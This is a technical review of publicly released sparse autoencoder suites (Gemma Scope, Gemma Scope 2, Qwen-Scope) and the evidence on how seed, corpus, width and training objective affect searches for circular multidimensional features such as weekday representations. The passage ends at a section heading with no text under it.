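# Reusing Released Sparse Autoencoders or Training Structured Dictionaries to Find Multidimensional Features

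## What Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope provide and what their makers decided

Language models represent some concepts in two or more dimensions rather than along a single direction. The days of the week, for example, lie around a circle in several models. Researchers call such a concept a multidimensional feature if it doesn't split into independent one-dimensional ones. To find these features, they can search a dictionary that another group has already released, meaning a learned set of directions for describing a model's internal vectors. They can also train a new structured dictionary, in which each unit spans several directions instead of one.

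The released dictionaries are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained on activations from one place in one language model. An activation is the vector that a layer computes for a token of text. The SAE learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A latent is one of these directions, together with the number that gives its strength on the current token. Nobody knows beforehand which layer represents a concept such as the day of the week most clearly, so searching for it requires SAEs at many layers, and few groups can afford to train them all. A released suite is a public collection of SAEs that covers all or nearly all of a model's layers.

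Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that most SAE work on modern language models had stopped at a single layer. Their own suite, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced on July 31, 2024, covers Gemma 2, an open-weight model family that Google has since replaced twice. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), released in December 2025, describes SAEs for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Alibaba released a suite for its own models in spring 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports 14 sets of SAEs for seven members of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of their weights.

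Within a layer, the makers can attach an SAE to the residual stream, which is the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, or to the attention output or MLP output, which are what the layer's two sublayers add to that vector. A base model is trained only to continue text, and a chat model has had further training on dialogue. The token count for Qwen-Scope comes from Alibaba Cloud's announcement, and the licence comes from Qwen's model card for one of the larger sets. The other details come from the three technical reports.

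| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; 27B at three layers | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B |
| Base or chat | Base; also chat 9B at three layers | Both, for every size | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B (chat) |
| Layers and sites | Every layer of 2B and 9B; residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Every layer; the same three sites | Every layer; residual stream only |
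| Widths (number of latents) | 16k at every layer, plus 65k (2B) or 131k (9B); up to 1M at a few layers | 16k and 262k at every layer; 16k to 1M at four layers | 32k, 64k or 80k for dense models; 32k and 128k for mixture-of-experts models |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
| L0 (average latents active per token) | Several values per position | Targets of 10 and 100 at every layer; 10, 50 and 150 at four layers | 50 and 100 |
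| Training tokens per SAE | 4 billion (16k), 16 billion (1M), 8 billion (the rest) | Not stated | 0.5 billion |
| Corpus | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; Gemma's replies to public prompts for chat SAEs | Pretraining data of the Qwen models |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | Custom Qwen licence with restrictions on use |

Some combinations of settings are missing, which matters to a search. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the makers' forum post, recommends the 262k width with an L0 between 30 and 60 to most users, and Google's model card for *Gemma Scope 2* gives much the same advice. But dictionaries with these medium settings exist only at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. A group that wants all the layers of Gemma 3 has to use sparser or denser ones. In Qwen-Scope's mixture-of-experts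 sets, the 32k width comes only with 50 active latents and the 128k width only with 100, so a difference between the two dictionaries could come from the width or the number of active latents.

An L0 label is also an average over a particular corpus, so it can differ from the average on other text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran two Gemma Scope SAEs labelled 36 and 70 on Wikipedia text and measured averages of 38.3 and 76.1. The labels are accurate enough for choosing a dictionary, though the difference could be larger on a corpus of bare weekday prompts.

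### What the suites cost to make

Lieberum and colleagues estimate that producing Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, with about 20 pebibytes of activations stored on disk. Activations for 8 billion tokens from one site at one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes. The suite contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting variants with different sparsity.

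The team chose to store activations on disk so that it could retrain at will with different sparsity settings. By its calculation, storing them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than generating them again. A group that knows its settings in advance can generate activations as it trains and skip the storage. It also needs far fewer dictionaries. A batch for one 131k-wide SAE took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

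Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports roughly 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. That is about five times the storage used for the first suite. Neither the announcement nor the technical report states how much compute was used. McDougall and colleagues say they discuss their training only where it differs from that of the first suite, which suggests but does not confirm that the token budgets per SAE were similar.

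The Qwen Team's account of its training gives no total for compute or storage either. The token count suggests a smaller effort than Gemma Scope, since each Qwen-Scope SAE was trained on half a billion tokens, between an eighth and a thirty-second as many as a Gemma Scope SAE. But the release still contains 544 SAEs, two for each of 272 layers, and few academic groups would train that many to look for a circular feature they might not find.

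### How JumpReLU and TopK decide which latents fire

In all three suites, the encoder first multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number zᵢ, the pre-activation, for each latent i. Nearly all of these numbers must then become zero, because an SAE is meant to explain each activation with few latents.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. The latent outputs its pre-activation zᵢ if zᵢ exceeds θᵢ and zero otherwise, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. TopK instead keeps the K largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so every token has the same number of active latents.

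Suppose that on the token "Tuesday" a Tuesday latent has a pre-activation of 3 and a Monday latent has 1. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 0.8 for both, both fire regardless of what else the sentence is about. With TopK at K = 50, the Monday latent fires only if fewer than 49 latents besides the Tuesday one exceed 1, so it may fire in some sentences and not in others.

Someone looking for a cluster, meaning a set of latents that together represent one feature, can group latents by how similar their decoder directions are (the directions they add to the reconstruction) or by how often they fire on the same tokens. Grouping by shared firing is less reliable in a TopK suite, because unrelated content can push the weaker members of a cluster out of the ranking. TopK can also let in weak, irrelevant latents to fill the quota on a simple token. A searcher can avoid some of these problems by using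 the released encoder weights to read the pre-activations before the ranking. Comparing decoder directions is slightly easier in the Gemma suites, because their makers held every direction to length one, so the dot product of two directions is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Lieberum and colleagues reproduce ratings in which human judges found latents from JumpReLU and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable, which gives little reason to prefer either method. But the judges rated latents one at a time, so an SAE that split the circle of weekdays into seven interpretable latents, one per day, would score very well despite breaking up a multidimensional feature.

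The training losses explain why pieces are likely. The first Gemma Scope minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents, and λ sets the price of each. Gemma Scope 2 replaces the second term with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between ‖f‖₀ and a target, which lets the makers aim at a chosen L0. TopK enforces the count directly. In all of these, what costs something is the number of latents switched on. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point of a plane, and most points then take two active latents. A wide dictionary can do it more cheaply by giving each short arc of the circle a latent of its own and firing one at a time. Researchers call this tiling. No term in any of these losses rewards an SAE for keeping the plane in one piece, and the searcher has to put it back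 together afterwards.

Gemma Scope 2 was also trained with a penalty on latents that fire very often. McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens by using an aggressive version of this penalty. Days of the week appear too rarely to be affected. But a feature that nearly every token carries, such as its position in the text, couldn't be represented by a single latent under that limit. It would have to be split across many latents that each fire on no more than 10% of tokens. The original Gemma Scope still has a group of very frequent latents, so it may be a better place to look for such features.

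### How Matryoshka training nests one dictionary in another

An ordinary SAE has to account for an activation once, with all its latents available. Matryoshka training, named after the Russian dolls, demands several reconstructions from the same list of latents: one from a short prefix of the list, one from a longer prefix, and so on up to the whole. In its general form the loss adds up the errors,

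Σₘ ‖x − x̂₁:ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

where x̂₁:ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. The earliest latents take part in every sum and must cope alone in the shortest one, so training pushes them towards broad and common features. Later latents can afford to be specific. McDougall and colleagues confirm that the early latents in their SAEs fire considerably more often than the late ones, although the ordering is not strict.

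The makers wanted to reduce absorption, in which a feature's main latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent carries the feature there. For example, a general weekday latent might not fire on "Tuesday" because a Tuesday latent already includes the weekday part. The nested loss penalizes this because the short prefix contains the weekday latent but not the Tuesday one, so its reconstruction is bad if the weekday latent doesn't fire. Google DeepMind says the technique resolves certain flaws of the first Gemma Scope.

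The nesting in Gemma Scope 2 probably both helps and hinders a cluster search. A circle should appear at more than one level of detail, with a few broad latents near the top of the list and narrower ones further down. The broad latents make the group easier to find. But each will tend to point in a similar direction to the narrow latents related to it, so a clustering method that expects seven equally broad latents around a circle may return a broad latent together with its narrower versions. Since the nesting follows the index, a searcher can also repeat the search on only the first part of the list, where the latents are broader.

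Gemma Scope offers a different way to study feature splitting, the tendency of one latent in a narrow SAE to become several in a wider one. For this purpose, Lieberum and colleagues released separate SAEs at every doubling of width from 16k to 524k, with matching sparsity coefficients, for layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. Someone who finds four latents for the months at 16k can check whether there are twelve at 131k. However, the SAEs are independent, so latent 500 in one does not correspond to latent 500 in the next.

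### What a shared dictionary is good for

Everyone who uses the same released dictionary shares its latent numbering. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* identifies its sample latents by layer and feature number, such as layer 31, feature 23266. The full address also includes the model, site, width and L0, and any reader who loads the right SAE gets exactly that latent. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists the Qwen-Scope SAEs layer by layer under fixed names, for use with SAELens, a common library for loading them. Researchers can therefore identify a cluster in a public suite with a short list of numbers, and another group can quickly check their claim about it.

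Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, saves more work by providing machine-written descriptions of what latents respond to, which programs can fetch in bulk. On its *Qwen Scope* page, a visitor can look up a latent by layer and index or search the descriptions. The site has not enabled searching by activation for Qwen-Scope, so finding which latents fire on a given text still requires running the model.

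Suites that cover whole model families make possible studies that would otherwise not be run. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether auto-interpretation labels still hold when the language, script or wording changes. It covers every layer of Gemma 3 27B with Gemma Scope 2, then repeats the core analyses on the 1B and 12B models and on Llama 3.1 8B, which has its own public suite, Llama Scope. The choice of public SAEs was deliberate, because the study audits the tools that practitioners actually have.

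Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope to study how models settle on an output language. By copying activations from one run of the model into another, they found a signal for English in the middle layers that acts like a single direction, but no set of SAE latents reproduced its effect. They point out that analyzing an SAE's latents cannot reveal anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, which limits what such work can establish. Similarly, if a cluster search finds no circle, the circle may be absent from the model or only from the dictionary. Comparisons across suites are also risky because Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope differ in activation function, loss and corpus as well as in the underlying model.

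### What a user can vary and what stays fixed

Users of these suites can choose the model size, layer, width and L0 from the released values. The Gemma suites also let them choose the site, and Gemma Scope 2 lets them choose between base and chat models. At its four selected depths, Gemma Scope 2 also includes repeat training runs with different random seeds, but only for one combination of width and L0.

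The makers fixed everything else when they trained the SAEs. The most important of these choices for multidimensional features is that every latent has one direction, so no setting in any of the suites gives a user a unit that spans a plane. The makers of Gemma Scope knew this was a limitation, and they listed how SAEs could efficiently capture circular features among the open problems they hoped others would take up. The corresponding list in Gemma Scope 2 omits this problem, and its makers write that they are now less excited about research into new SAE architectures. A future release from the same team therefore seems unlikely to have blocks, the multi-direction units of structured dictionaries.

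The training corpus is also fixed, and it is private. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) classes the training data of all three suites as proprietary, unlike the open SlimPajama corpus behind Llama Scope. Anyone can repeat an analysis of the released weights, but nobody outside Google or Alibaba can retrain the dictionary with only one thing changed. Suppose a group trains a structured dictionary on Gemma 3 and finds a circle that Gemma Scope 2 lacks. The new dictionary differs in both its training text and its unit. To learn which one made the difference, the group must also train an ordinary SAE on its own text, so the released suite saves it little work.

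All three suites exclude some activations from SAE training. The Gemma suites leave out those from the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The Qwen Team filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which cluster on the first token of a sequence, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the exact threshold is not public. A searcher who feeds the excluded activations to an SAE is using it on inputs it never trained on.

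According to Qwen's model card, SAEs trained on a base model are reasonable tools for its post-trained descendants in most situations. Lieberum and colleagues found some support for this in Gemma 2 9B. When they inserted reconstructions into the chat model, the base model's SAEs damaged its predictions barely more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, though the base model's SAEs did less well when compared by reconstruction error.

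Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how much finetuning changes SAE latents. He finetuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a logical-inference task and compared activations before and after. At layer 22 the raw activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960, but the latents of a 262k-wide Gemma Scope 2 SAE had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7 the similarity of the latents was 0.874. Some of the change arises because a small shift in activations can push a latent across its threshold, so the figure probably exaggerates how far the concepts themselves moved. But a cluster is a list of particular latents, so if different ones fire after finetuning, the list needs checking again, even where the reconstruction is still good. Gemma Scope 2 reduces this problem for Google's own chat models because its makers finetuned each chat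 SAE from the weights of the base one, which keeps the two dictionaries comparable.

### When the model of interest has no suite

SAE suites are released after the models they cover, and some models may not get one. Google's documentation lists Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3, but no suite for Gemma 4. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, so a group planning its work cannot assume there will be a third Gemma Scope.

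Researchers who wanted SAEs for Gemma 4 in 2026 trained their own. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, did so because it had no other option. For Gemma 2, the project also trained two small SAEs but took its main results from Gemma Scope. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes SAEs with 6,144 latents at one layer of Gemma 4 E2B, trained on image patches from 50,000 pictures with three random seeds. Even if a suite trained on text had existed for Gemma 4, it would have been a poor fit for this study of images.

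Qwen-Scope covers the Qwen3 models only in their base form and only at the residual stream, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* adds SAEs for the chat versions at all three sites, trained on a public corpus. Qwen3.8-27B has already followed the 27B model in Qwen-Scope, and the SAEs available for it are one user's set of 64, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. The set covers every layer, but its SAEs are half as wide as Qwen-Scope's for the older 27B model, and each was trained on 110 million tokens instead of 500 million. All of those tokens come from coding text, which presumably contains few sentences about weekdays.

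The easiest option is to stay with the older model. Gemma 3 is as suitable as its successor for studying how language models represent cyclical concepts in general. A group that has to audit a particular current model doesn't have that option, and often has to train its own dictionaries.

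## What a released dictionary owes to its seed, its corpus and its training objective

An SAE's encoder and decoder weights start as random numbers determined by an integer called the seed, and changing the seed can make the same training procedure produce a different dictionary. The dictionary also depends on the training text and the loss. Someone who finds seven weekday latents in a public suite therefore needs to know whether another run, with equally sensible choices, would have produced the same seven. If not, the cluster may reflect that particular dictionary more than the model.

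### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested the effect of the seed. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed changed.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them for comparison using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both.

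By this rule, two runs shared only 42% of their latents. In a larger experiment, with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. A blog post by EleutherAI, both authors' research group, reports about 53% for a pair of TopK SAEs, so the share varies between experiments. The similarities fall into two groups, close counterparts and largely unrelated pairs.

Many latents remain unmatched even when more seeds are compared. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. The misses are therefore concentrated in particular latents, and the trend across seeds suggests that some of these would remain unmatched however many seeds were added.

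A researcher also can't identify the irreproducible latents by checking whether they make sense. One latent in the first run responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description could predict when the latent fires with an accuracy of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the second run has a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Latents that appear in more runs have better descriptions on average, but many that appear in fewer runs also have good ones.

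### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated this experiment on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About half of the latents were stable, which the paper defines as reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

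That is much more encouraging than the Pythia result. But the rule leaves out the encoder, and the two results also differ in model, site and width, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is real.

The unstable latents mostly respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, against 11% for stable latents. They also contribute little. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones fire less often, but switching off the stable ones still had a much larger effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

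It is unclear whether weekday latents would return. They are rare in ordinary text, and in both studies the latents that fail to return tend to be rare. But weekday latents respond to a word's meaning, or at least to a whole word, and such latents usually do return.

How often latents reappear across training runs depends heavily on the training objective. The following results are for SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

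| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The oldest design in the table, a ReLU with an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations, is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs worst. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between L1-penalized runs than between TopK runs. This helps explain why some earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents were shared, though those SAEs were also smaller.

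At the same explained variance of 0.902, the TopK dictionary has three times as many unstable latents as the JumpReLU one. Qwen-Scope is the TopK suite, so it probably depends more on its seed than the Gemma suites do. Its shorter training is another reason to expect this, since both studies found that longer training makes runs agree more. But longer training does not remove all unstable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

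Gemma Scope 2 may have gained some stability from its Matryoshka training. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a similar method made training runs more consistent. Nobody in these studies measured this effect on Gemma Scope 2 itself.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed helped Balagansky and colleagues match latents between neighbouring Gemma 2 layers in an earlier study. It could also affect a search for clusters. If a weekday cluster turns up at layers 11, 12 and 13, these may not be three independent findings, because three SAEs of the same width may have started from the same random directions, and some of the agreement could come from that.

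### When two latents count as the same feature

All these percentages assume that two latents are the same if their directions are close. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare this test with two others: whether the latents fire on the same tokens, in proportion to each other, and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. The tests can disagree completely. They prove that two SAEs can both reconstruct every activation perfectly even though a latent in one has exactly the same direction as a latent in the other and never fires on the same input. Two such SAEs can also have latents that fire identically but have perpendicular directions.

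This matters when a latent splits. Suppose one run has a single weekday latent, and another run has seven latents with the same direction, each firing on one day and contributing equally. All seven match the single latent perfectly in direction, but each has a firing similarity of only √(1/7), or about 0.38, and fails a threshold of 0.7. A one-to-one pairing can also match only one of the seven to the single latent, which leaves the other six without their true counterpart.

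Their own method gives a graded answer instead of a yes or no. It assigns each latent a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's activation energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation. An optimal-transport calculation then moves one dictionary's mass onto the other's latents over the smallest total distance, treating latents that fire together as close. A latent may divide its mass among several counterparts, so in the weekday example the single latent would send a seventh of its mass to each of its seven counterparts.

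In one real pair, from SAEs trained on a tiny model of children's stories, both latents responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The calculation sent 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but that mass made up only 54.76% of what the second received. The first latent is therefore nearly contained in the second, which a single similarity score would not show.

Suvorikova and colleagues also examined which latents account for the disagreement between runs, using GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and a 33-million-parameter story model, with five seeds at each of two widths. The strongest latents, which hold half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, which hold a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. This agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues found using a different method, and suggests that runs are somewhat less consistent in how they learn rare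 concepts.

How much two runs agree can also depend on the text used to compare them. On the smallest model, the runs disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. This effect did not hold in the three larger models with ten seeds. Still, anyone who claims that two runs contain the same weekday cluster should state which similarity measure they used and on what text.

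### Absorption in Gemma Scope

The training loss causes absorption, so retraining with a new seed will not remove it. Absorption is also the fault with the most direct evidence from Gemma Scope. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied whether SAE latents track the first letter of a word, a useful test because the correct answer is always known. It used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at widths of 16k and 65k.

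Their clearest example is latent 6510 in a 16k-wide SAE at layer 3, which appears to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fires on every such word and on nothing else. But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can identify the word's first letter.

Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" in its various spellings. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise words starting with S, and latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's. This is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually does. When the researchers removed latent 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once they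 had taken the probe's direction out of it, so the "short" latent had been supplying the first letter through that direction.

Chanin and colleagues used a toy model to show why training produces this. They built artificial activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed one feature, present in 5% of inputs, so that it appeared only alongside another, present in 25%. The latent for the common feature no longer fired when the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two.

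With one latent per feature, the pair needs 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input on average. Absorption reduces this to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 with equally good reconstruction. An L1 penalty also favours absorption, because when both features are active, a single unit-length direction along their sum needs an activation of √2, while two separate latents need a total of 2.

Weekdays have the same structure. If each day's latent absorbs the general weekday direction, the seven decoder directions become more alike, which helps a search that groups latents by direction. But absorption can be uneven: if the Tuesday latent absorbs the general direction and the Friday latent does not, reconstructing Friday also requires the general latent. A cluster without that latent would show a circle with Friday out of place, and the researcher might attribute this to the model rather than the dictionary.

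Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the width or sparsity was unlikely to solve it. In Gemma Scope, the first-letter latents of sparser SAEs tended to be usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those of denser SAEs missed fewer words but fired on more words that didn't start with the letter. No SAE identified first letters as well as the probe did.

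The first-letter results predate Gemma Scope 2, which uses Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. Anyone relying on that improvement should therefore rerun the first-letter test at the layer they plan to search.

### The effect of width

A wider dictionary can represent finer distinctions, but it is not obvious which width gives the right ones. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that the 16k-wide Gemma Scope SAE at layer 0 has separate latents for words beginning with "L" and with "l". Neither latent is wrong, but a searcher who expects one latent per letter will find only one of the two.

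In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues matched latents by decoder direction across dictionaries of different widths and concluded that no width yields a canonical set. They also trained small "meta-SAEs" on the decoder directions, and these split single latents into more specific parts. On this view, latents are convenient pieces of the activation space, and a dictionary of a different width will divide that space differently.

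Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute this, arguing that wider dictionaries keep the common features that narrower ones find and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in a 4,000-wide SAE had a match in all five of the wider SAEs. On three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), the widest SAEs best recovered general and specific features together. In some cases a general feature faded as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, which a search at one or two widths would miss.

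The 70% is good evidence that splitting is less universal than its reputation suggests, but it doesn't settle the matter for circles, because the theory behind it doesn't apply to them. Peng and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is unique if any small set of its directions is linearly independent. An SAE needs at least three directions to cover a plane, and three directions in one plane are never linearly independent, so the result excludes the plane of a weekday circle.

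Width also affects how well runs with different seeds agree, but the reported effect varies. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell steadily as they widened their Pythia SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the width from 16k to 65k lowered the unstable share from 8.0% to 5.1% at layer 7 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

They also trained their own TopK SAEs, which are not part of Gemma Scope, on Gemma 2 2B, the model most relevant here. The stable share fell with width at all three layers they tried. At layer 18, it fell from 68.1% at 16k to 50.9% at 65k. The unstable share stayed at or below 2.4% at layers 12 and 18. So on Gemma 2, a wider dictionary has more latents that some runs find and others don't, but few that appear in only one run. The 16k dictionaries are therefore a sensible place to start a search, and the wider ones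 can add detail.

### The effect of the corpus

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and they tend to represent what its training text contains. A dictionary trained on news would probably have more latents for weekdays than one trained on source code, even if the model represents weekdays equally well on both kinds of text.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. They present this as a success, and it is one compared with principal component analysis, whose directions mostly had no matches and whose match rate never exceeded 15%. But for someone searching a dictionary for features, it means that 41% to 74% of the latents could change with the training text.

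*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the training text changed the set of latents more than any other setting it varied, including the seed. The seed also mattered, but less in small dictionaries. If this holds in general, the experiments on seeds understate how much a released dictionary could have differed, because each kept the text fixed.

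None of this evidence comes from Gemma Scope. Its training text is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the original run with a new seed. If they compared the suite with their own dictionary, they could not tell how much of the difference came from the corpus.

### Repeating a result and retraining the dictionary

Researchers use "reproducible" in two senses, and a released suite provides only one. Because its latents have shared numbers, anyone can repeat a reported analysis exactly and catch mistakes in it.

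Repeating an analysis exactly doesn't test whether a weekday cluster would appear again in another training run. Ten groups could confirm the cluster in the same Gemma Scope SAE, but their evidence would still come from a single training run. They would also share the same errors. Every study that takes latent 6510 to mean "starts with S" will miss "short", and if several of them report that the model treats "short" oddly, their agreement will look like confirmation.

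A group that trains its own dictionaries can train three with different seeds and report what all of them contain, but other groups can check the details only if it also publishes the dictionary files. A modest standard, whether a group reuses a dictionary or trains its own, would be to publish the indices of the latents and look for the same structure in a dictionary from a different run. For Gemma 3, the repeat runs in Gemma Scope 2 already make this comparison possible at some layers.

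### Whether different latents can describe the same circle

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a more forgiving reading of the seed experiments. They argue that we should expect instability if concepts lie on manifolds, which are curved shapes with few dimensions, such as circles. Many different sets of latents can represent the same manifold equally well. Paulo and Belrose had raised a similar possibility themselves.

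Two training runs can find the same plane and still share no matching latents. For a circle in that plane, one run might place three latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another might place them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct every point of the circle. But each latent's nearest counterpart in the other run is 60° away, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

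This leads to the prediction that when single directions fail to match across seeds, the subspace they span will still match. If so, a searcher should report planes and need not track which latents span them.

The argument is weaker for finely tiled circles. With seven evenly spaced latents, neighbours are about 51° apart, so every latent is within 26° of its nearest counterpart in another run, and their cosine similarity is at least 0.90. Even four evenly spaced latents always pass the 0.7 threshold. If a Tuesday latent has no match in a second run that also covers the weekday plane with seven evenly spaced latents, the choice of tiling cannot be the reason. The latent's direction probably has a component outside the plane. Equivalent tilings can explain more of the missing matches for concepts that occupy several dimensions, because directions can be farther apart there.

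Bhalla and colleagues offer the idea as an explanation of other people's results. Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to testing it on ordinary SAEs, by looking at all the unstable latents of a run together. The directions of the unstable latents spread over roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. The main directions among the unstable latents in one run accounted for nearly as much of the unstable latents in another run as in their own. A classifier trained to pick out unstable latents by direction in one run worked almost as well in another.

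This supports the prediction only loosely, because the region pools well over a thousand latents, many of which respond to fragments of words, and takes up most of the space. A random 500-dimensional subspace would already contain about 65% of any set of directions on average. The result shows that unstable latents gather in the same broad region each time, but not whether the plane of any particular concept reappears.

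Gerasimov and colleagues also built a toy version with known answers, in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. As predicted, SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the subspaces they spanned were more alike than chance would produce. By the arithmetic above, latents spread evenly around the plane would nearly always have matched, so these SAEs probably learned less regular arrangements. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only to have found one mechanism that could produce instability, not to have explained every unstable latent in a real model.

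A direct test would take one known circle, find its latents in several training runs, and compare the planes they span. Any two planes in the same model may have something in common, so the test would need a baseline, such as planes spanned by equally many unrelated latents. The first Gemma Scope has only one seed, but the test could use the repeat runs in Gemma Scope 2 if weekdays form a clear circle at one of the four depths.

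## Weekday and month circles found by clustering latents in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the weekday circle, which became the standard example of a multidimensional feature, by searching ordinary SAEs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), they grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. A few of the groups represented the days of the week, the months of the year or the years of the 20th century, in order around a circle. Other researchers had already found circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, but Engels and colleagues believe they were the first to find circular representations of concepts that a language model uses.

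### Whose dictionaries they searched

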